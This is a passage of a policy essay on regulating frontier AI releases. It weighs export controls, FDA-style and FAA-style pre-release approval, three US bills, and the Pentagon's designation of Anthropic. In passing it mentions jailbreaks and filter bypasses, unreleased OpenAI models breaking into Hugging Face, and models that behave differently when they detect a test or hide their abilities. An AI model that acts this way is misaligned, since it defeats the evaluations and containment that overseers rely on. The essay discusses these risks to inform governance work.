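Officials have presented the order as a warning to the rest of the industry. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government. OpenAI, which was holding back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, did not know what was happening in Anthropic's talks and had to work out separately what officials wanted.

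Deciding each case separately would soon strain the government. Anthropic's case required scores of meetings and staff from many agencies. If five developers each released three such models a year, and each case took 18 days, the reviews would total 270 days a year. Officials would have to run several reviews at once with the same few specialists from CAISI and the NSA.

They would also need a rule for deciding which flaws matter. Anthropic believes that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a government that recalled a model for any such flaw would have to recall them all. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four questions:

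- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first question, because weaker models gave the same results. A shared scale would make such arguments easier to compare, but the companies drafting it sell or invest in the models being scored. The government would still have to check the scores and decide what score is too high.

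Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control describing the technical features that concern it. This would help address a gap in the June order, which named only two models. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the intervention, notes reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June and that the controls did not cover it. A foreign employee barred from using Mythos 5 could therefore have been free to use a stronger model.

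Relying on export law also harms other countries. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order cut off allied governments' safety institutes and network defenders, the people who could help find the next flaw. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason to depend less on American AI.

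R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can track. Fable had something close to one because every user depended on Anthropic to run the model, so a single letter to the company was enough to cut off all of them. The same letter would have had almost no effect on the use of a model whose weights were already public.

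## When a government must approve a model before release

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a law written for exports to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release. If pre-release approval had been required, Anthropic could not have released the model until a government body agreed. A bill introduced in the US Senate this December would require this approval for advanced AI. Medicines and aircraft have needed approval for decades, so there is good evidence of how approving agencies behave.

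### How approval works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the best-known approval system. A company that wants to sell a new drug pays for the trials and submits the results. FDA staff reanalyse the data, inspect factories and sometimes consult outside experts. The burden of proof is on the company, which must show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. If the FDA turns the application down, it sends a letter listing the defects. The company can correct them and try again, or ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. It may not sell the drug in the meantime.

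Heron's developer would send an AI agency the results of its uplift trial and of its attempts to get past the filters, along with its argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The agency might repeat part of the trial and attack the filters itself. If the agency's biologists could not agree on whether 14 percentage points mattered, the developer could not release Heron. Under a precautionary designation, doubt also counts against the model, but the company decides how much doubt is too much.

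If the government instead has the power to block a model after notice, the release goes ahead unless the agency stops it. The FDA handles early trials in people this way. A company files its plan and may start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. An agency with this power over AI could stop Heron just as firmly, but it would have to decide before the deadline. If its staff were too busy with another model to do so, Heron would go on sale.

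The two systems therefore differ only when the agency has not yet decided. In the earlier worked example, a missed danger cost society $100 billion and 5% of models were over the threshold, so releasing an unreviewed model has an expected cost of $5 billion. If waiting for the review costs $500 million, approval has the better default. For models with a 0.1% chance of being over the threshold, the expected cost falls to $100 million, so it is better to release them without waiting. The two defaults cost the same when the chance is 0.5%. This assumes that the review would catch the danger and that a later recall would come too late. On these figures, approval suits a small group of the most capable models, and notice is enough for the others.

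### The three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of both powers. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to put advanced models through a federal safety evaluation before offering them commercially (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

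*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were current in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
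| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can stop a release | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Standard | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| If officials do nothing | The company can release | The company cannot release | The company can apparently release a model that meets the standards |

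Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a full approval system. Hashim and colleagues call it a licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act places the burden on the developer, who cannot release a model without approval. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had favoured independent monitors inside AI companies, which is closer to the SAFE AI draft.

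The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to companies. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains that under the first version, licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would certify that the company was following it. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if it was used only inside the company.

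The SAFE AI draft gives the government the most control over testing. Government evaluators would examine models before companies used them internally and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and require people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most of these measures would start only after 18 months, though the secretary would get emergency powers almost at once.

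The developer and the government's experts might well disagree about Heron's 14 points. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release Heron until it had persuaded the experts. The SAFE AI draft would replace the company's phrase "significant help" with the government's standard, and government officials inside the company would probably see the trial before it was finished. But the release could go ahead unless the secretary acted to stop it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left the judgment about Heron to the company if a verifier had accepted its framework. A disputed trial result would hardly be an imminent catastrophe.

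Hashim and colleagues do not report a review deadline, a formal burden of proof or a route of appeal for any of the three bills. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI draft promise "strong government oversight and due process" but do not explain what the process would be. These details matter most under the MONITOR Act, because an official with the power to approve models could stop one by leaving its application unanswered. Under the other two bills, the official would have to issue an order, which the company could challenge.

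Outside groups are divided over how much power the government should get. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to this. Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. In June, Anthropic had said that it supported a power to block unsafe models.

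None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends in early January will lapse, and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### What drug approval shows about incentives

People often expect an approving agency to be too cautious, because the harm from a wrong approval is easier to see than the harm from a delay. Families of patients harmed by a bad drug will ask who approved it, but patients who die while a good drug is under review rarely know it could have saved them. Officials at an AI agency would face the same imbalance.

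Drug regulators also face pressure to decide quickly. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. The usual target for a standard application was initially 12 months and later 10. A drug is not automatically approved if the FDA misses its deadline, but the delay exposes the agency to complaints from companies and Congress.

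In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined when the FDA approved new drugs between 1950 and 2005. They found that after the review deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. For drugs submitted since January 1993, they then compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

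| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If manufacturers withdrew 2% of the drugs approved at other times (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean they withdrew about 10% of those approved just before a deadline. The intervals are wide because safety withdrawals are rare. The study also could not assign deadlines at random, so the drugs approved just before a deadline may have included more of the difficult ones, which would have had safety problems however long the FDA took. FDA staff disputed some of the data. In 2012, Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

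A deadline for reviewing AI models would keep an agency from blocking a model by never answering, but it could also lead reviewers to approve a doubtful model because time has run out. A law could reduce that second risk by letting the agency extend a review once, for a stated reason. The FDA, for example, can add three months to a drug review when a company submits important new data late in the process.

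Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, examined whether the FDA demands the right amount of evidence. A useless drug is usually allowed no more than a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. A stricter limit keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones, unless the trial is larger and slower. Isakov and his colleagues used American data on deaths and disability to estimate the harm from each error for 25 of the most lethal diseases, then calculated the limit that would minimise the expected harm.

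For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best limit was about 24% to 28%. These patients lose little by taking a drug that fails and a great deal if the agency rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which many patients survive for years, the best limit was 1.2% to 1.5%. By this estimate, the standard of 2.5% was far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

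This is the cut-off rule applied to individual diseases. The figures depend on how the model weights side effects and lost years of life, and FDA reviewers can be more flexible than a single percentage suggests. But the result undermines the idea that approving agencies are simply too strict or too lax. It also suggests that an AI regulator should not require equally strong evidence about every danger. The regulator should require much stronger evidence that a model won't help with a pandemic virus than that it won't help with minor fraud.

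Approving a model differs from approving a drug because the tests are worse. A drug trial gives the product to the kind of people who will use it and records what happens to them. Nobody can run such a trial of Heron on terrorists, so the agency would have to infer the danger from tests in which graduates follow a harmless procedure. Some models, unlike drugs, also behave differently when they detect a test. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist.

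Slow reviews are also a problem. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a little over ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a ten-month review of Opus 4.5 would have ended long after Opus 4.6 was ready. A developer may also retrain a model, give it new tools or change its filters every few weeks, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. The agency would need to decide which changes required another review. Reviewing every change would delay repairs to faulty safeguards. Drug law sensibly avoids a similar delay by letting manufacturers strengthen some safety warnings on a label before the FDA approves the new wording.

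### What aircraft certification shows about capacity

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the checking on its behalf. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told senators that doing all this work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

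The FAA used to appoint these employees one by one, and they dealt directly with the agency. In 2005 it created a system that let a large company choose and manage them itself, in a unit that answered to the FAA. Fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw Boeing's unit, which had about 1,500 members.

That was the arrangement when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017 after about five years. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

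Boeing first designed MCAS to make small movements at high speed. It later extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, based on readings from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA test pilots and engineers knew of the change, but key officials responsible for certification and pilot training did not. The FAA then agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

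A House of Representatives committee published the fullest investigation in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. It also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of employees who did checks for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

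The FAA was also slow to reverse its approval. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency sent pilots a warning and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Even an agency with the power to ground an aircraft may hesitate to withdraw a certificate it has granted, which is one reason to demand the evidence before granting one.

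Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and give them advisers within the agency. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, including their assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond. The FAA must also examine new kinds of critical design before it delegates the checking to manufacturers. These reforms are reasonable, but they did not remove the conflict of interest. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees but had not eliminated them, because the company still influenced matters such as their pay.

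An AI agency with too few experts would also be tempted to let members of a developer's safety staff approve some tests on its behalf, since they would know the model far better than any official. But the 737 MAX shows that an agency can safely delegate routine checks only if it has enough staff of its own to notice what isn't routine. Much of the important evidence about frontier models concerns abilities that no earlier model had, so an AI agency could delegate much less. The SAFE AI draft would instead put government employees inside the company, and the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would use outside verifiers.

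Aviation is a poor guide in other ways. Its standards come from decades of accident investigations and a good understanding of how metal, engines and control systems fail. Certifiers can test a part until it breaks. AI has no comparable record of failures, and nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe per million conversations. Even with aviation's advantages, the FAA approved a design with a serious flaw.

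### Danger before release

Unlike an uncertified aircraft in a hangar, an unreleased AI model can threaten people outside the company that built it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them. A thief could also steal a model while its developer waited for approval.

Drug regulators address part of this problem by checking a drug before a company first gives it to people, years before approval for sale. The SAFE AI draft would do something similar by testing models before internal use. This helps only if a company can contain the model during the tests that come before the check, which OpenAI failed to do. If the training run itself is dangerous, the check would have to come even earlier, before there is a finished model to examine.

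In the earlier example of five developers that each release three models a year, reviewing each model before internal use and again before release would mean 30 reviews a year instead of 15. If each review takes 30 days, the agency will usually have two or three under way, and more when several developers finish models at the same time.

### Delay, scarce experts and foreign competition

The most common objection is that approval would be slow. A 30-day wait would equal about two-fifths of the time between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and users would lose the model's benefits during that time. The delay may also reduce safety if network defenders are waiting for the model. Supporters can answer that the review could start before the model is finished, so officials who had followed the training and testing would have less left to do at the end. Lawmakers could also limit the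 requirement to models that a first screen flags for dangerous abilities, and allow vetted defenders to use a model during the review.

This answer is convincing for a model whose tests give a clear result. It doesn't help much with Heron, because a better trial might take a year. The agency would have to choose between blocking the model for longer than its useful life and approving it on evidence the agency considered inadequate. It might avoid this choice by approving Heron with filters or for limited groups of users, and an approval system would probably settle many close cases this way.

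The objection that the government has too few experts is harder to answer. An agency that must answer every application needs more people than one that chooses what to test, and CAISI's $10 million a year would not pay for enough of them. *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan wrote for the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They may well hire faster. But the government would still need its own experts to oversee them, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the July version of the Act for neglecting the office responsible for that oversight.

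Verifiers are also scarce. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Demand is therefore already rising. In drug approval, company fees fund the reviewers. Lawmakers could fund more AI reviewers the same way, without tying the fees to fast decisions. Even so, it takes years to train people who can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

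Others fear that requiring approval would let foreign rivals take the lead, especially in China. President Trump gave this reason in May for rejecting a 90-day review. But a developer could keep training its next model during a review, so it would lose sales more than research time. If the law also covered foreign companies' models sold in the United States, those companies would compete there on equal terms with American developers. China itself has required providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, though much of that assessment concerns forbidden political content.

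The objection is stronger when a similar foreign model is available to download. Refusing to approve the American model would then mostly hurt honest customers, because attackers could still use the foreign one. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports independent checks before release but accepts that safety cases cannot control abilities that spread through published research or other routes outside the developer's control. Requiring approval therefore protects most when the American model is well ahead of anything an attacker can already get. But if regulators relaxed the requirement whenever a rival caught up, they would be using the same reasoning OpenAI uses to allow itself to lower its own safeguards.

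Approval would also give officials a way to punish a company they disliked. CAISI staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so the Commerce Department may not be a fully independent home for a new regulator. In June the government had to send Anthropic a letter to stop Fable, but an approving agency could block a model by leaving its application unreviewed. The usual protections are a deadline, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the agency, and each has drawbacks. Judges can check whether officials followed the law, but few could tell whether a 14-point difference is dangerous, and most models would be obsolete before a six-month appeal ended.

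## Who is entitled to accept risk on the public's behalf

A surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even if the operation goes well. Similarly, Heron's developer might assess the model's risks perfectly and still have no right to expose strangers to the danger that remains. Improving the tests would not settle whether it has that right.

The people entitled to choose how much risk is acceptable may not be the ones who should judge whether a particular model exceeds that limit. Under the cut-off rule, the probability that Heron is over the threshold is a question of fact, but the cut-off depends on what people value.

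### Consent and harm to outsiders

Heron's customers accept its terms of service, and investors in its developer chose to buy shares, but neither group can accept a risk for a stranger who has never used the model. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one of the tests risk managers use to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent to it, one person could stop every new airliner or power station. People already put up with small risks from their neighbours' driving, partly because they want to drive too. A more workable test is whether the people exposed get a fair share of the benefits, and whether the risk is small enough that they have no reasonable complaint.

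A "small enough" risk is harder to define for AI than for most dangers. With its filters, Heron adds 0.0004 expected attacks a year. If each attack would kill 10,000 people (an invented figure), that is 4 expected deaths a year, or an annual risk of about one in two billion for each of the world's 8 billion people. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, which is 2,000 times higher. But applying that limit to everyone on Earth would permit 8,000 expected deaths a year from a single model. A limit on individual risk suits a power station, because its danger falls mainly on people nearby. For Heron, someone must also choose a limit on total expected deaths, and biologists cannot derive that limit from the uplift trial.

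The consent argument is therefore mainly an objection to companies choosing the acceptable level of risk. If the public had already agreed to a limit, a company that measured its model honestly would only be applying that limit.

### Democratic accountability

If billions of people cannot each consent to a risk, they might at least control whoever decides for them. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much danger or blocks too many useful models, but not a chief executive, an auditor or a trustee. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity when they decide about safety, but the public has no way to dismiss them.

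Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the best claim to set risk thresholds, and accountability to voters supports their view. Whoever sets a threshold must decide how much weight to give the cost of safety measures and how cautious to be when risk estimates are poor. That can mean putting a value on a human life or on the interests of future generations. Companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model, but regulators can make them openly and consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators have done. Regulators can also give vulnerable people extra protection. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

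Even a cautious company makes choices for other people. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to dozens of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could repair important software. Americans for Responsible Innovation called this responsible but voluntary, and argued that releasing such models should not depend on a developer's judgment alone. Anthropic also decided whose software got attention first, without giving small hospitals or water companies a say.

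Democratic control of these decisions is often weak, because an election covers many subjects and the official who approves a model may be several appointments away from any voter. A majority can also accept a danger that falls mostly on a minority. For threshold determinations, someone who answers to voters should choose the people who interpret uplift trials and be able to replace them, but voters don't need to interpret the trials themselves.

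### Expertise

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by deciding for themselves. For example, someone who wants to avoid poisonous mushrooms does well to obey a mycologist. The philosopher David Estlund objects that being right does not give someone authority over others, and he calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

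Raz's argument works fairly well for the judgment about Heron. A public that wanted a limit on weapons risk would do better to follow competent, honest biologists than to guess what 14 percentage points mean. But the biologists have no special knowledge of how many expected deaths a new medicine would justify, so Estlund's objection is strong when they choose the limit.

Estimating Heron's total risk requires knowledge from both the developer and the government. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers.

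| Argument | How much risk is acceptable | Whether this model exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and outside harm | Strong reason not to leave it to the developer | Weaker, if the developer applies a limit that the public has accepted |
| Democratic accountability | Favours a public body | Favours experts whom a public body can replace |
| Expertise | Experts can explain the consequences of each limit but have no special right to choose | Favours people with the relevant knowledge, if they are honest |

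A precautionary designation falls between the two columns, since it also involves choosing how much doubt to accept.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed public authority over frontier AI, but to different degrees. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. Government bodies would evaluate models and inform decisions about how to govern them. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing system similar to aircraft certification. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this a "sharply different answer", because the government could block or reverse a release under Anthropic's proposal but not under OpenAI's. Critics say the draft bill Anthropic was circulating by October was much weaker.

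OpenAI has written that the democratic process should answer many of the most important questions about military and police uses, and that companies should help inform those decisions, "not make them". Its June blueprint nearly reversed these roles for model releases, with the government informing the decision and the company making it. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national requirements, which could give the government control over the limit but would still leave open who judges whether a model meets it.

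Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he also called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that means a limit of zero, which no developer could show it had met. When OpenAI released Astra three weeks earlier, it claimed only that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, so someone still has to decide what is sufficient.

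### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Letting a government make that decision assumes that officials will act to protect the public. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a reason to doubt this, though it concerned military contracts and not a danger threshold.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

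Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Formal designations under two procurement laws followed in early March.

The Pentagon had a democratic argument, because elected leaders and their appointees answer for how a country fights and a software supplier does not. Dario Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that the department should not have to accept. But the department could have solved that problem by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. OpenAI says its own agreement with the department also limits use for domestic surveillance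 and autonomous weapons. The two companies' terms may differ in ways that mattered to officials, but their similarity makes it harder to explain Anthropic's punishment by its restrictions alone.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin set aside one of the two designations and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version first. Lin found that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if officials had given it notice and a chance to reply.

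On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it might design a product so that some function is unavailable, even if its motives are good. Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, but it trains the next one, and the department cannot use old models forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

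Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

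Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the courts disagree about why officials acted. Even if the appeals court is right about the motive, its reading of the law is a problem for safeguards, because a filter that refuses to help with hacking also makes a function unavailable. The ruling covers only what the government buys, but the government is a valuable customer, and a developer might weaken a filter so that officials don't call it a risk too.

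### Secrecy and people in other countries

Lin could identify the mistake about Claude because the government had filed its whole record in public. The government might have tried to keep the record secret. The law behind the designation she set aside restricts court review when officials limit what they disclose, though an analysis in Lawfare argues that the restriction may shield only the decision to withhold information. A company that challenged its treatment under the unpublished US framework for covered frontier models would have even less information to support its case.

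Officials are also democratically accountable only to their own country's public, and about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If American officials approved Heron, a European regulator could keep it off the European market but could not stop an attacker elsewhere from using it to make a weapon that reaches Europe. American officials can also end everyone's access to a model, as they did with Fable in June.

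Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards and assess risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would offer the technology to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Other governments would get a voice, which they mostly lack now. But a country that rejected the rules could lose the benefits of the models and still be attacked by people using them.

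### Procedures that would help any decision-holder

People who disagree with a decision have more reason to accept it if they can see how the decision-maker reached it and can challenge it. Four procedures would help, whether a company or a government decides.

| Procedure | If Heron's developer decides | If a government agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Explain why 14 points is or is not "significant help" | Give the developer the evidence behind an order, with secrets removed |
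| A known standard | Publish the threshold and the required safeguards before testing | Publish the abilities that bring a model under control |
| A right to contest | Let staff and outside evaluators file objections that leaders must answer | Let the developer reply before an order takes effect |
| Review by someone else | Send disputes to people whom management did not appoint | Send disputes to a court or another agency |

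American law already offers a partial model. Lin relied on earlier cases in which courts required the government to take three steps before labelling an organisation a security risk: notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing. Courts have applied this rule even to groups accused of terrorism, so extending it to AI developers would not be special treatment. The rule has an exception for emergencies, such as when a suspect might move money abroad before officials can freeze it. In an emergency, an AI agency could likewise suspend a model before hearing from its developer, provided the order lapsed after about a week unless the agency gave its reasons.

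The reviewer must also be someone who did not make the original decision. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, about two weeks after the formal notice, and Anthropic replied. In June, Hegseth, who had made the original decision, refused to reconsider it. The appeals court accepted this as a sufficient hearing, but a company's reply is unlikely to persuade an official who has publicly attacked the company.

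Reviews must also be quick. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was at war. The court ruled more than six months after Anthropic sued. A specialist panel that had to answer within two or three weeks would be more useful to a developer, though it would need its own experts.

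The right to appeal an agency's decision usually helps only the developer. The company will appeal if an agency wrongly blocks Heron, but a wrong approval may go unchallenged, because the company has no complaint and the people at risk may not know there was anything to challenge. Lawmakers could correct this by giving a public advocate access to the evidence and the right to appeal approvals. The advocate could also challenge a company's finding that its model is below the threshold, which nobody outside the company now has a clear right to do.
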